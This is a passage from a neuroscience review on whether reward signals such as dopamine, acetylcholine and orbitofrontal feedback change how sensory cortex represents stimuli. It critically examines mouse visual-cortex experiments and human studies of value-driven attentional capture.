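Roelfsema and Van Ooyen found this scheme as efficient in classification tasks as supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the correct answer. The model shows how reward could shape a representation in the strong sense. If two networks receive the same images but are rewarded for sorting them differently, feedback will mark different hidden units in each, and the networks can learn to represent different features.

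The original version has no eligibility trace and needs its reward immediately, so it addresses which synapses should change but not how they can learn from a delayed reward. Rombouts, van Ooyen and colleagues point out that it is also limited to sorting each input into one of several categories. Rombouts, Bohte and Roelfsema (2011), in *How attention and reinforcers jointly optimize the associations between sensory representations*, combined the feedback with a method for learning the value of actions in a sequence, so that a network could learn tasks rewarded only at the end.

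Some evidence from monkeys fits the model. *Reinforcement Learning of Linking and Tracing Contours in Recurrent Neural Networks*, which describes a later network of the same kind, cites recordings from a curve-tracing task in which monkeys had to select the correct curve. Neurons in the visual cortex responded more strongly to the curve the monkey chose, even when it chose wrongly. The model requires this because the feedback has to mark what led to the actual choice before the outcome is known. Kilgard (1998), in *Nucleus basalis activity enables spatial and temporal plasticity in rat auditory cortex*, describes an experiment in which Recanzone and colleagues gave two groups of monkeys the same sounds and touches. One group had to respond to changes in the touch and the other to changes in the sound. In each group, the cortical map reorganised only for the sense the monkeys were using.

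Recanzone's result can't separate the effect of attention from that of usefulness, because the sense that the monkeys attended to was also the one that helped them do the task. Arsenault and Vanduffel's first experiment is hard to reconcile with the model. While macaques judged the colour of a square, stimulating the VTA changed how their brains represented faint stripes that were irrelevant to the choice. According to the model, feedback from the chosen response should have left the synapses involved in representing the stripes unmarked. Perhaps driving the VTA directly bypasses a safeguard that matters for ordinary rewards, or perhaps the brain has other ways of selecting synapses. In the model, the broadcast signal conveys how the outcome compared with the network's prediction, while the feedback marks the synapses that mattered to the choice, whether or not the choice was good.

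### Acetylcholine from the basal forebrain

Three years before the dopamine experiment, *Cortical map reorganization enabled by nucleus basalis activity* (Kilgard and Merzenich, 1998) reported an even larger effect from pairing tones with stimulation of the nucleus basalis, a cluster of neurons in the basal forebrain that supplies the cortex with acetylcholine. Kilgard's doctoral thesis gives the details. The rats heard a tone with each burst of stimulation 300 to 500 times a day for 20 to 25 days, and the area of primary auditory cortex that responded to the tone nearly doubled. Four rats also heard two other tones on the same schedule, but never within eight seconds of the stimulation. Those tones had no measurable effect on the map.

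The burst of current was the same whatever the rats heard, but its effect depended on the sound. In untrained rats, neurons responded to a range of about one octave when a tone was slightly louder than the quietest they could detect. Pairing the current with a single long tone left that range much the same. Pairing it with a rapid train of short tones widened the range to about 1.5 octaves, and pairing it with two different tones in random order narrowed it to 0.7. So acetylcholine seems to make the cortex learn more from whatever input is arriving, while the pattern of sound probably determines what it learns.

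Timing mattered less than it did with dopamine. The stimulation began 50 milliseconds after the tone started in 15 rats and 200 milliseconds before it in six, with no apparent difference in the result. In those six rats, the tone began just as the 200-millisecond burst ended, but the signal probably still overlapped with the tone because the researchers had chosen a current strong enough to alter brain rhythms for a second or two. The result therefore may not conflict with the three-factor rule, which gives no credit to activity that follows the signal. In the 2001 dopamine experiment, the losing tone began well after the current had stopped.

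To test whether acetylcholine was responsible, Kilgard destroyed most of the neurons that supply it to the cortex in two more rats. Stimulation no longer enlarged the area of cortex that responded to the tone, though two animals are too few for a strong comparison. Only about a third of the neurons that project from the nucleus basalis release acetylcholine, so other chemicals may contribute. *Beyond traditional approaches to understanding the functional role of neuromodulators* describes stronger evidence for acetylcholine's role. Pairing shifted the tuning of auditory neurons towards the paired tone, but not when drugs blocked one family of acetylcholine receptors.

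Under natural conditions, acetylcholine seems to mark events as important, whether good or bad. *Cholinergic activity reflects reward expectations and predicts behavioral responses* reports recordings from mice that learned which cues predicted which outcomes. Their acetylcholine neurons responded to cues that predicted reward, and more to surprising rewards than to expected ones, as dopamine neurons do. But unpleasant events also increased their firing. An unsigned prediction error, the size of δ without its sign, best described their activity when good and bad surprises had different weights. If good surprises count fully and bad ones count half, the synapse in the worked example would strengthen by 0.061 after an unexpected pellet and by 0.030 after an equally unexpected shock. If the signal were δ itself, the shock would weaken the synapse.

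Kilgard cites work by Weinberger and colleagues in which a tone that predicted a foot shock produced stronger responses in rodents' auditory cortex, and the change lasted for weeks. A larger response therefore isn't enough to tell whether an animal likes or fears a tone. Reward and punishment can determine which sounds the cortex represents in detail, while the difference between good and bad is stored somewhere else.

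Other findings suggest that "importance" only loosely describes what acetylcholine signals. *Acetylcholine is released in the basolateral amygdala in response to predictors* interprets release in the amygdala as a mixture of salience and novelty. Stimulating the acetylcholine fibres there helped mice learn that a cue predicted reward, but the mice wouldn't work for the stimulation alone, unlike the rats that pressed a bar for VTA current. *Reward contingency gates selective cholinergic suppression of amygdala neurons* cautions that some apparent responses to reward may come from licking. The signal also varies within the basal forebrain. Robert, Kimchi and colleagues (2021), in *A functional topography within the cholinergic basal forebrain for encoding sensory cues*, found that responses to sounds, punishment and missing rewards differ from one part of it to another. Chaves-Coira, Barros-Zulaica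 and colleagues (2016), in *Modulation of Specific Sensory Cortical Areas by Segregated Basal Forebrain Cholinergic Neurons*, traced the inputs to touch and auditory cortex in mice to separate groups of neurons. The brain might therefore be able to promote learning in one sense at a time, which would partly explain how the signal reaches the right synapses, though it wouldn't explain how particular synapses within a sense are selected.

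### Signals from the orbitofrontal cortex

The orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that helps animals predict and compare outcomes, has a more direct route to some sensory areas. In *Value-guided remapping of sensory cortex by lateral orbitofrontal cortex*, Banerjee, Parente and colleagues (2020) trained mice to lick for water when their whiskers touched one grade of sandpaper and to hold back for another. Once the mice were experts, the researchers reversed the rule. They tracked the same neurons throughout, in the outer (lateral) orbitofrontal cortex and the whisker area of touch cortex.

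Orbitofrontal neurons responded strongly to the unexpected rewards just after the swap, and less as the mice relearned the task. Their response to a third sandpaper, which always earned the same small reward, didn't change, so general excitement probably doesn't explain the effect. The touch cortex changed more slowly, and many of its neurons kept preferring the old rewarded texture at first, then switched to the new one as the mice improved. When Banerjee and colleagues used a drug to silence the lateral orbitofrontal cortex after the swap, the mice relearned poorly and the touch neurons largely failed to switch. The same mice could still learn that a brand-new texture earned a reward, so this route seems to matter more for revising an association than for forming one.

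Banerjee and colleagues also found fibres running from the orbitofrontal cortex to the touch cortex, and they concluded that these carry the teaching signal. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the drug acted on orbitofrontal neurons whatever their targets, and the signal could have travelled through other regions. *Orbitofrontal-sensory cortical interactions in learning and adaptive decision-making* (Rao, Six and colleagues, 2025), a review that shares an author with the Banerjee paper, nevertheless describes the experiment as silencing that specific pathway. The touch neurons may also have failed to switch because the mice hadn't relearned the task, rather than the reverse.

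Most of the orbitofrontal neurons that responded to a surprising reward also responded when a mouse licked for the formerly rewarded texture and got nothing. Banerjee and colleagues call the orbitofrontal signal a value prediction error, but a signed error would be positive in the first case and negative in the second. The shared response looks more like surprise about an outcome, although the whole population might still distinguish good surprises from bad ones.

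This experiment is more informative about the mixing claim than the pitch maps are, because the textures stayed the same while their values changed. Some touch neurons changed their responses with the reward, and after relearning, their responses also depended on whether the previous trial had gone well. Others kept responding to a particular texture regardless of its reward. So in mice, a primary sensory area can carry information about both texture and reward, although its neurons are quite specialised.

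People may keep sensory and value signals further apart. *Human orbitofrontal cortex signals decision outcomes to sensory cortex during behavioral adaptations* reports that, in a brain-imaging version of the task, the touch cortex opposite the stimulated side handled detection and discrimination, while the touch cortex on the same side came to represent the value of the outcome. Orbitofrontal activity came before the touch cortex response, but Rao and colleagues caution that imaging alone can't establish which region was driving the other. They also note that direct fibres from the orbitofrontal cortex to the primary visual and auditory areas seem to exist only in rodents. In monkeys and people, the connections run mainly to later stages of visual and auditory processing, so reward signals on this route may influence how the brain represents objects and speech more than how it represents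 edges or pitches.

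## How much of visual learning depends on reward?

Reward signals can reach the visual cortex by several routes, but most of what the cortex learns may not depend on them. A mouse that passes the same two bushes every night might learn to tell them apart even if it never finds food in either. To measure what reward contributes, researchers have to show the same sights to rewarded and unrewarded animals, but some influential studies of visual learning trained only rewarded animals.

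### Reward-related changes in primary visual cortex

The primary visual cortex (V1) is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. In 2006 Marshall Shuler and Mark Bear reported that its neurons can come to signal when a reward is due. They fitted rats with goggles that flashed light into one eye or the other, and a drop of water followed a few seconds later. At first the neurons responded only to the light. After repeated pairings, according to MIT News, many stayed active after the flash until the water arrived.

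Part of this effect doesn't depend on reward. In *Visual Cues Predictive of Behaviorally Neutral Outcomes Evoke Persistent but Not Interval Timing Activity*, Monk, Allard and Hussain Shuler (2021) found that V1 activity also outlasted a light that predicted an outcome of no importance to the animal, but this activity did not track the time until the outcome.

Reward timing is information about the reward, so finding it in V1 doesn't show that V1 represents the light itself any better. Poort, Khan and colleagues (2015) looked for better representation of the visual stimulus in *Learning Enhances Sensory and Multiple Non-sensory Representations in Primary Visual Cortex*. Their mice ran along a virtual corridor whose walls switched abruptly from circles to stripes. Licking a spout produced soya milk when the stripes were vertical and nothing when they were tilted by 40 degrees. Most mice learned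 the difference within three to six days. Over that time, the share of V1 neurons that responded more to the rewarded stripes rose from 12% to 32%, and the share that responded more to the unrewarded stripes rose from 12% to 19%.

Poort and colleagues argued that mere exposure couldn't explain this, because the mice ran past circles on every trial, yet V1's responses to the circles became neither stronger nor more selective. But usefulness wasn't the only difference between the circles and the stripes. The circles didn't appear suddenly, for example, and the mice probably paid them less attention. A cleaner test would be to show the stripes to mice that got no milk.

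Henschke, Dylda and colleagues (2020) made that comparison in *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex*, using seven groups of nine mice. Six groups saw stripes of a single orientation for 15 minutes a day over five days, and the seventh saw none. Before and after this, the team showed every mouse four orientations on a screen, outside any task. In mice that had learned to lick for water in a striped corridor, more V1 neurons responded selectively to the orientation of those stripes than before, and the population's preferred orientation had moved about 14 degrees towards it. Mice that ran through the same corridor without water showed no significant change. The share of selective neurons fell in mice that watched the stripes drift across a screen at a constant rate, also without water.

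The mice didn't have to learn a task for V1 to change. One group received water at random points along the corridor, whatever they did, and its V1 changed in the same direction. However, all the rewarded groups were thirsty, and they spent 80% of their time running, compared with 34% for the unrewarded groups. Mice that ran more did not show larger changes in V1, either among the rewarded mice or among the unrewarded mice. Henschke and colleagues still accepted that running might have contributed, because all the rewarded groups ran so much.

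Five of the mice then learned a second corridor, with tilted stripes, where they got the same water reward as in the first. The share of neurons that responded in only one of the two corridors rose from 13% to 29%. Since the rewards were equal, a difference in value can't explain why V1 came to distinguish the corridors better. Exposure could explain it, but no mice ran through both corridors without water to test this.

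### Exposure without reward

Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, compared rewarded and unrewarded exposure on a much larger scale. They lined four-metre virtual corridors with pieces of large photographs of natural textures, such as leaves or circles, and played a sound at a random point in each corridor. For the rewarded mice, the sound signalled that water was now available in one corridor but had no meaning in the other. A second group ran through the same corridors for similar periods and heard the same sounds, but never got water there and wasn't thirsty. A third group ran through corridors lined with plain stripes, as a control for the effects of the virtual environment itself.

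The team recorded between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons at once, in V1 and in the higher visual areas around it, which process the output of V1 further. They analysed only moments when the mice were running, which left out the pauses in which rewarded mice drank. For each neuron, they calculated how well its activity separated the two corridors:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / [½(σ₁ + σ₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's average activity in the two corridors, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. If a neuron's activity averages 6 units among leaves and 4 among circles, with a standard deviation of 5 in both, its d′ is 0.4. The team counted a neuron as selective if its d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction, so a selective neuron could still respond quite unreliably from one moment to the next.

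After about two weeks, many more neurons in the medial visual areas, those nearest the midline of the brain, were selective for leaves or circles. This happened with and without reward, but not in the mice that had seen only stripes, so running through virtual corridors was not enough to cause it. Zhong and colleagues concluded that most of the changes that accompany learning a visual task are due to unsupervised learning, which extracts patterns from experience without rewards or correct answers.

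There is good evidence that the medial areas changed in both groups. The p-value, the probability of seeing at least as large a difference by chance alone, was 0.007 for four rewarded mice and 0.0003 for nine unrewarded ones. The evidence that the groups changed by the same amount is weaker, because the team compared each group with its own earlier recordings, and with four mice in one group a moderate effect of reward could easily go unnoticed. The results for other areas don't fully match the paper's description, in which the lateral areas did not change and the anterior areas changed only with reward. The listed p-values are 0.034 for the lateral areas in rewarded mice and 0.020 for the anterior areas in unrewarded ones. Since the team ran many such tests without correcting for their number, results of this size may be due to chance.

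The mice also learned a finer distinction. The team introduced a second piece of the leaf photograph, which never led to water. The rewarded mice licked for it at first, as if it were the original, and later stopped. To see how the brain handled the new picture, the team drew a line through the space of neural activity from the typical response to the original leaves to the typical response to the circles, and measured where the new response fell along it:

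similarity = (distance to circles − distance to leaves) / (distance to circles + distance to leaves)

If the leaves are at 1 and the circles at −1, a new picture at 0.6 is 1.6 from the circles and 0.4 from the leaves, so its similarity is (1.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.6. If the picture later moves to 0.1, its similarity drops to 0.1. The population's response to it is then no longer nearly the same as its response to the original leaves, and other patterns of activity distinguish the picture.

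The similarity was lower in trained mice than in untrained ones, most clearly in the medial areas, and it was also lower in the unrewarded mice. Neither leaf picture had ever led to water for the unrewarded mice, so a difference in reward could not have caused their brains to separate the two. This is the study's strongest evidence against the idea that animals represent fine differences only when those differences have consequences.

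### Faster learning after exposure

If mice learn about textures by running past them without reward, that experience should also help them when one texture starts to predict water. Zhong and colleagues tested this with new mice. Eleven ran through textured corridors for ten days without reward, seven ran through striped corridors instead, and five had no experience of virtual corridors. All then trained for five days in textured corridors, one of which led to water. The mice that already knew the textures learned fastest, although all three groups did well by the end.

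Artificial networks show a similar benefit. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) found that a network learned categories from fewer labelled images if it had first learned the main patterns of variation in unlabelled ones.

The important comparison is between mice that had seen the textures and mice that had seen stripes, since both groups were used to virtual corridors. These groups differed significantly only on the second of the five days (p = 0.035). The mice that had seen stripes also differed from the completely inexperienced mice on the first day. Some of the early advantage therefore probably came from familiarity with the corridors in general, and the evidence that knowing the particular textures helped is modest.

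In *Distinct streams for supervised and unsupervised learning in the visual cortex*, Zhong and colleagues conclude more broadly that most learning is unsupervised. Their results don't support that conclusion for V1, where the proportion of selective neurons barely changed with or without reward. The increase that Poort and colleagues had seen in V1 didn't appear even in Zhong's rewarded mice, so the experiment can't show that it would have appeared without reward. Henschke and colleagues looked for the increase in unrewarded mice and didn't find it. The result was similar in the primary auditory cortex of the rats that only heard tones in the 2001 study. Zhong and colleagues suggest that differences in the tasks or measurements might explain the disagreement about V1. The choice of pictures might also matter, because V1 neurons are well suited to detecting the orientation of stripes, while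 a texture such as leaves depends on combinations of features that higher areas may represent better.

However, V1's responses to the new and original leaf pictures also became less similar, including in unrewarded mice. Counting selective neurons can miss this kind of change, because their number can stay about the same while the pattern of responses across them changes.

The "unrewarded" mice may still have had reward signals. They got no water, but nobody measured or blocked their dopamine. Mice run on wheels without being given a reward, so running may itself be rewarding, and new surroundings may trigger some of the same signals as reward. Any such signal would have accompanied both leaves and circles, so it couldn't have taught the brain which was which. But it could have made synapses easier to change, as acetylcholine from the basal forebrain seems to do. Giving mice dopamine blockers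 during exposure without water rewards would test this.

### The shape of population activity

Counting selective neurons also reveals little about how prominent a distinction is in the whole population's activity. *How reward and experience shape neural population dynamics in mouse visual cortex* (Madrid Carvajal et al., 2026) therefore reanalysed part of Zhong's data to find out how many dimensions the activity had.

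Imagine recording two neurons and plotting each moment as a point on a graph, with one neuron's activity on each axis. If the neurons always rise and fall together, the points form a line, and one number is enough to describe both neurons. If they vary independently, the points fill a cloud, and the description takes two numbers. The same idea applies to thousands of neurons. One common measure is the participation ratio, where each λ (lambda) is the variance of the activity along one of its main directions:

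PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

With three equal variances of 1, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. With variances of 8, 1 and 1, it is 100/66, or about 1.5, because one direction has most of the variance.

Madrid Carvajal and colleagues used the participation ratio to check another method, which describes the activity as a sum of components. Each component is a set of neurons that share a time course within a trial and vary in strength from trial to trial. The estimated rank is the number of components beyond which adding another improves the description only a little. After learning, the estimated rank averaged 3.00 in rewarded mice and 4.17 in unrewarded mice. The two largest components accounted for 90.1% of the variance that the method could explain in rewarded mice and 78.6% in unrewarded mice.

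The largest components also separated the two textures better in the rewarded mice. In the unrewarded mice, only the smaller components separated them strongly, so the information was present but made up a smaller part of the overall activity. A brain area that responded mainly to the strongest patterns in its input would therefore distinguish leaves from circles more easily in a rewarded mouse. The participation ratio was lower with reward in every area examined, but the estimated rank in V1 stayed stable, and most of the effect was in the higher areas.

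If this result holds up, reward influences how prominently the visual cortex represents a distinction it has already learned through exposure. But the analysis covers only three mice per group, and the list of unrewarded mice gives one identifier twice. If that isn't a typo, there were only two unrewarded mice.

The statistics also overstate the evidence. The paper reports a p-value of 0.028 for the difference in rank. With three mice per group and one value per mouse, the lowest p-value the test can give is 0.1, because six values can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways and perfect separation gives 2/20. The reported effect size fits six values per group, so each mouse seems to have been counted twice, once at the corridor entrance and once at the sound. The tests of individual areas also treated five random samples of neurons from each mouse as separate data points.

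Some of the difference may also have existed before learning. On the first day, the estimated rank at the corridor entrance was already 3 in the rewarded mice and 4 in the unrewarded mice. The largest components separated the textures better in the rewarded group overall, but the team found no significant evidence that this gap widened with learning. The rewarded mice were thirsty throughout, which could have made them more alert from the start. The team removed the effects of running speed but had no recordings of whisking, sniffing or preparation to lick. These behaviors can all affect the visual cortex and may be more common in a mouse that expects water.

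### Passing signals and lasting changes

Reward-related activity is common in the visual cortex from moment to moment, whatever reward does to visual representations over weeks. Zhong and colleagues found neurons in the anterior visual areas that seem to signal value. Their activity built up as a rewarded mouse ran through the leaf corridor and dropped when the water came. The build-up began several seconds before the first lick, so it didn't just reflect licking. When the new leaf picture appeared, these neurons were more active on runs where the mouse licked for it than on runs where it didn't. The signal disappeared once the mouse learned that the picture brought no water. The unrewarded mice had no comparable signal.

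Souza, Vieira and colleagues (2026), in *Reward coding across mouse visual cortical areas*, found reward-related activity much more widely. They analysed recordings of 54,039 units in six visual areas, taken from 54 trained mice that earned water by licking when a picture changed. A unit is a series of spikes that probably comes from one neuron. To count as reward-modulated, a unit had to respond consistently around the time of the water. Its response also had to differ both from its activity during a later replay of the pictures without water and from its activity when the mouse missed a change. About a fifth of the units (11,032) met these criteria, of which 7,229 were less active with reward and 3,803 were more active. The share that were less active ranged from 51% in the anteromedial area to 86% in V1.

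"Suppression" may be a misleading word for some of these responses. If a neuron becomes more active as the mouse expects water and then returns to normal, its activity drops when the water arrives but not below its usual level. Souza and colleagues found that activity built up before the reward in 91.5% of the suppressed units. When they moved the baseline for one measure of the response a second earlier, the share of units with a negative score fell from 71.6% to 54.5%. The ordering of areas from V1 to the anteromedial area did not depend on this measure.

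Licking could also complicate the reward signal, because water typically arrived about 10 milliseconds after a lick, too soon to separate the two events. The team therefore compared rewarded licks with bouts of unrewarded licking, and between 75% and 89% of the reward-modulated units in each area responded differently to the two. This suggests that licking alone doesn't explain the signal, although the pictures the mice saw just after the licks also differed.

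None of this shows that reward changed how the mice represented the pictures. Suppose a V1 neuron fires 20 times a second for one picture and 5 times for another, and drops to 3 for about a second whenever water arrives. If it still fires at 20 and 5 the next time the pictures appear, the water has affected its activity but not its tuning. To detect a lasting change, researchers have to present the same pictures before and after training, preferably with no reward available. Souza and colleagues recorded from mice that had already learned the task, so they have no recordings from before training.

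Strong signals during a task can leave visual tuning unchanged. In *Existing function in primary visual cortex is not perturbed by new skill acquisition*, Jeon, Fuchs and colleagues (2022) used a device to detect chosen patterns of V1 activity in mice and rewarded the mice for producing them. V1 activity changed considerably during the task, but its visual tuning was intact when the team tested it outside the task. However, the rewarded patterns were not paired with matching pictures, so the result doesn't rule out a change in tuning when reward follows something the animal sees.

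The gain in V1 selectivity that Poort found was partly temporary. It was smaller when expert mice ran through the corridor doing a smell task and ignored the stripes. Henschke and colleagues found a more lasting change, which was still measurable on an ordinary screen after training had ended.

A brief response to reward might help produce a lasting change in a neuron's selectivity. Henschke and colleagues found that neurons that became selective for the rewarded stripes had, on average, responded more strongly to the arrival of water than neurons that lost that selectivity. The reward response could mark the neurons that are about to change, though this is only a correlation. Souza and colleagues point out that earlier experiments had implicated acetylcholine in the learning of reward timing in V1, but they did not measure acetylcholine themselves.

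### Food photographs and juice

Sambuco and Versace (2026), in *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals*, separated the effect of what a picture shows from the effect of what it predicts. They scanned the brains of 23 people who looked at pictures, including photographs of appetising food. Each food photograph had a red or yellow frame, and one colour meant that the viewer could have orange juice a few seconds later, while the other meant no juice. The same photograph could signal juice for one person and no juice for another, so across the group the content of the photographs could not explain a difference between the juice and no-juice conditions.

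The visual cortex responded more to food photographs that predicted juice than to neutral scenes, while food photographs that predicted nothing produced about the same response as neutral scenes. Sambuco and Versace describe this as a larger response to food photographs that predicted juice than to those that predicted nothing. That doesn't quite follow, because each comparison they report for the visual cortex was with neutral scenes. They did compare the two kinds of food photograph directly in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that responds to expected reward, and found a large difference.

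This experiment gives no evidence of a lasting change in representation. The signal was the colour of the frame, and the researchers told people what it meant, so the effect required no gradual learning. People also had to decide whether they wanted the juice, which gave them a reason to look at those photographs more carefully. The effect most likely came from a temporary increase in attention. A person who later saw the same photograph without its frame might represent it as before.

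### What reward adds to exposure

In higher visual areas, neurons seem to learn most distinctions between natural textures from exposure. Zhong's unrewarded mice came to represent two pieces of the same photograph differently, though neither had gained any value. A learner with a neutral world model would have to learn this way, improving its knowledge of what is there without changing its values.

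Reward made a clearer difference in V1. The number of neurons selective for the stripes increased when striped corridors had water, but not when the same corridors had none. This supports the shaping claim, although thirst or running could have caused some of the difference. In the reanalysis of Zhong's data, reward may also have made a known distinction more prominent in the population, but the sample is too small for much confidence.

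The evidence that visual and reward signals mix in the same neurons varies by brain area. Poort and colleagues found signals of anticipation and choice in the same V1 neurons that preferred the rewarded stripes, so a single neuron could reflect both the orientation of the stripes and the prospect of milk. In Zhong's mice, the medial neurons that distinguished the textures responded about the same to the new leaf picture whether or not the mouse licked for it. The prediction of reward was mainly in the anterior areas. Souza and colleagues found reward signals in every area they examined, but did not test whether those units' responses to particular pictures had changed.

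Neither Henschke's team nor Zhong's had a comparison group of equally thirsty mice that got the same amount of water away from the patterned corridors. Such a group would have ruled out thirst and total reward as explanations. The researchers also chose which corridors the mice saw, so their experiments did not test reward's indirect influence on where an animal goes and what it looks at.

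## Does past reward change what people notice?

Reward could influence what an animal learns by changing where it looks, without changing how its brain represents what it sees. Psychologists have studied this in people, mostly with displays of coloured shapes and small amounts of money. Their main finding is value-driven attentional capture (also called value-modulated attentional capture), in which something previously paired with reward draws attention involuntarily. They usually measure it by how many milliseconds it delays a person's response to something else.

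### Once-rewarded colours as distractors

Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011), in *Value-driven attentional capture*, trained 26 people on a simple search task. Each trial showed six circles of different colours, and the target was the one that was red or green. People had 600 milliseconds to press one key if the white bar inside the target was vertical or another if it was horizontal. After a correct answer, the screen showed how much money they had earned. For half the people, correct responses to red earned 5 cents 80% of the time and 1 cent otherwise, while green did the reverse. The colours were swapped for the other half. A correct response was worth 4.2 cents on average for one colour and 1.8 cents for the other. The researchers didn't mention this difference, and people had 1,008 trials in which to learn it.

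In the next task, people looked for the odd shape out, such as a diamond among circles. Correct answers no longer earned money, and the researchers told people that colour was irrelevant. On half of the 480 test trials, one of the other shapes was red or green. People took 665 milliseconds on average to respond when neither colour was present, 673 when the display included the lower-paying colour and 681 when it included the higher-paying one. Error rates did not differ between conditions.

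The 16-millisecond delay was only about 2% of the response time, but it was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Another measurement, in 24 new people, suggests that the distractor did draw attention. People are slow to return their attention to a place it has just left, and responses were 66 milliseconds slower when the target appeared where a high-value distractor had been on the previous trial than when it appeared elsewhere.

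The original experiment gives weaker evidence that the amount of reward mattered. The paper compares the high-value distractor with no distractor and reports a linear trend across the three conditions, but these are the same test when the conditions are evenly spaced. It doesn't compare the two colours directly. *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture* (Anderson, Laurent and Yantis, 2011), a follow-up, does make that comparison. Every shape in its test was white except the distractor, so the distractor stood out. Responses took 655 milliseconds without a distractor, 710 with the low-value colour and 728 with the high-value colour. A lone coloured shape therefore slowed responses by 55 milliseconds, and higher value added another 18 (p = 0.004).

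Someone who has searched for red hundreds of times might keep looking for it out of habit, even without a reward. In the first paper, ten people did the same training for a flat fee of $25. When tested later, they took 602 milliseconds to respond without a distractor, 606 with a red one and 593 with a green one. Ten people are too few to rule out a small effect, but the follow-up included a better control. Eighteen people trained without trial-by-trial rewards, and the colour they had searched for then delayed them by only 2 milliseconds more than a colour they had ignored. Habit alone can still capture attention. Anderson and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which people searched for the same letters for so long that the letters drew their attention even when irrelevant. Reward seems to produce a similar effect much faster, since a later group showed it after 240 training trials.

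### Capture that costs money

*Reward can modulate attentional capture, independent of top-down set* points to a remaining weakness in this design. During training, the rewarded colour marks the target, so people repeatedly select it. Money might make them select it more intently, in which case the colour would later capture attention because they had practised selecting it, not because of its value.

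Le Pelley, Pearson and colleagues (2015), in *When goals conflict with values*, attached reward to a colour that people never had to look at. The target was always a grey diamond, shown among circles that were all grey except one. The colour of the odd circle signalled whether a fast, correct response on that trial would earn a large or a small reward. In the eye-movement version, people had to look quickly at the diamond, and they lost the reward if they looked at the coloured circle instead. Looking at the colour that signalled a large reward therefore lost them the most, yet they looked at it more often than at the colour that signalled a small reward.

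In a key-press version of the task, Garre-Frutos, Lupiáñez and Vadillo (2025), in *Value-modulated attentional capture depends on awareness*, awarded 0.1 points for every millisecond under one second and multiplied the points by ten when the high-value colour was present. A response at 700 milliseconds earned 30 points with the low-value colour and 300 with the high-value colour. A delay of 15 milliseconds reduced the score by 1.5 points with the low-value colour and 15 with the high-value colour. Anyone trying to maximise their points should therefore have been faster when the high-value colour appeared.

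*Effects of outcome revaluation on attentional prioritisation of reward-related stimuli* reports that the colour goes on capturing attention after the rewards have stopped and it no longer carries useful information. This argues against the explanation that people look at the circle because its colour shows how much is at stake. People also don't have to earn the reward. In a study by Bucker and Theeuwes (2016), *Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture*, people did a task in the centre of the screen while irrelevant colours appeared, and high or low rewards followed the colours whatever the person did. This was enough to produce capture later, in a test without reward. The reward doesn't have to be money either. *Distraction driven by reward history* reports similar effects when people learned from the feedback that they were supporting an association that fights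 pollution.

### The link to dopamine

Anderson, Kuwabara and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Dopamine in Value-Based Attentional Orienting*, looked for changes in dopamine during capture. They used positron emission tomography (PET) to track a radioactive substance called raclopride, which binds to D2 and D3 dopamine receptors. Dopamine binds to the same receptors, so when the brain releases more dopamine, less raclopride can bind.

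Twenty people trained one evening, with rewards of $1.50 and 25 cents. The next day they did the shape search during two hour-long scans, one with the formerly rewarded colours as distractors and one without. For each of ten parts of the striatum, the team calculated:

release (%) = 100 × (B₀ − B₁) / B₀

B₀ is raclopride binding in the scan without distractors, and B₁ is binding in the scan with them. If binding drops from 3.00 to 2.85, the estimated release is 5%. If it rises to 3.15, the estimate is −5%, meaning the brain released less dopamine with the distractors present.

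In three of the ten regions, all on the right side of the brain, people whose responses slowed more also released more dopamine. Two of these regions were in the caudate nucleus and one was in the rear part of the putamen. One person's scan was unusable, so the result comes from 19 people.

A correlation across people doesn't show that dopamine draws attention to old reward cues. Noticing a cue might instead cause dopamine release, or some other trait might increase both. The original experiment had already found more capture in people with a smaller visual working memory and, after long training, in more impulsive people. The timing is also imprecise, because capture was detectable only in the first 300 of the 1,200 trials, whereas each scan gave one figure for the whole hour.

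In the half of the group with less capture, dopamine release was lower when the distractors were present. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these people resisted distraction by suppressing dopamine. But the team had picked the three regions because dopamine release there correlated with capture, so splitting the same people by capture was almost certain to show a difference between the halves. The split therefore adds little independent evidence.

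A second scan study, *Linking dopaminergic reward signals to the development of attentional bias* (Anderson, Kuwabara and colleagues, 2017), measured dopamine during training, comparing rewarded and unrewarded searches in 11 people, and then tested them for capture. Those who had released more dopamine in the right anterior caudate during rewarded training later showed more capture, with a correlation of 0.82. This order is more informative, because the later capture can't have caused the earlier release. However, with 11 people, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 0.44 and 0.95, and it was the largest of ten correlations the team tested, so it is likely to be an overestimate. A trait such as general responsiveness to reward could also explain the link.

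The better test is to change dopamine and see whether capture changes. *Exploring reward-related attention selectivity deficits in Parkinson’s disease* comes close to this by testing the same patients on and off medication. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and the medication partly replaces the missing dopamine. High-reward and low-reward distractors affected the patients about equally, as one would expect if value-driven capture needs dopamine. But medication didn't restore the difference or change how distractible the patients were overall. This is evidence against a simple account in which more dopamine means more capture. It is weaker evidence against a role for brief, well-timed bursts of dopamine, because medication raises dopamine broadly and may not reproduce them.

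Current reward also affects how strongly old reward cues distract people. In *Reward predictions bias attentional selection*, Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2013) let people earn money for finding certain shapes while formerly rewarded colours appeared as distractors. The colours distracted people most when they had just received a high reward and expected another, although these rewards had nothing to do with the colours. So reward may affect both how a colour comes to attract attention and how strongly it does so later. We can't tell from the two PET studies whether dopamine is responsible for either effect.

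### How long capture lasts

In the first experiments, capture continued for hundreds of trials after the money had stopped. Of the 24 people who had done the short training, 19 came back between 4 and 21 days later and repeated the test with no further rewards, and the high-value colour still slowed them by 16 milliseconds.

The longest delay on record comes from Anderson and Yantis (2013), who reported that colours still captured attention more than half a year after training. Later papers sometimes overstate this delay. For example, Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues (2026), in *The role of selective attention in value-modulated attentional capture*, cite the same experiment as evidence that capture lasts over a year.

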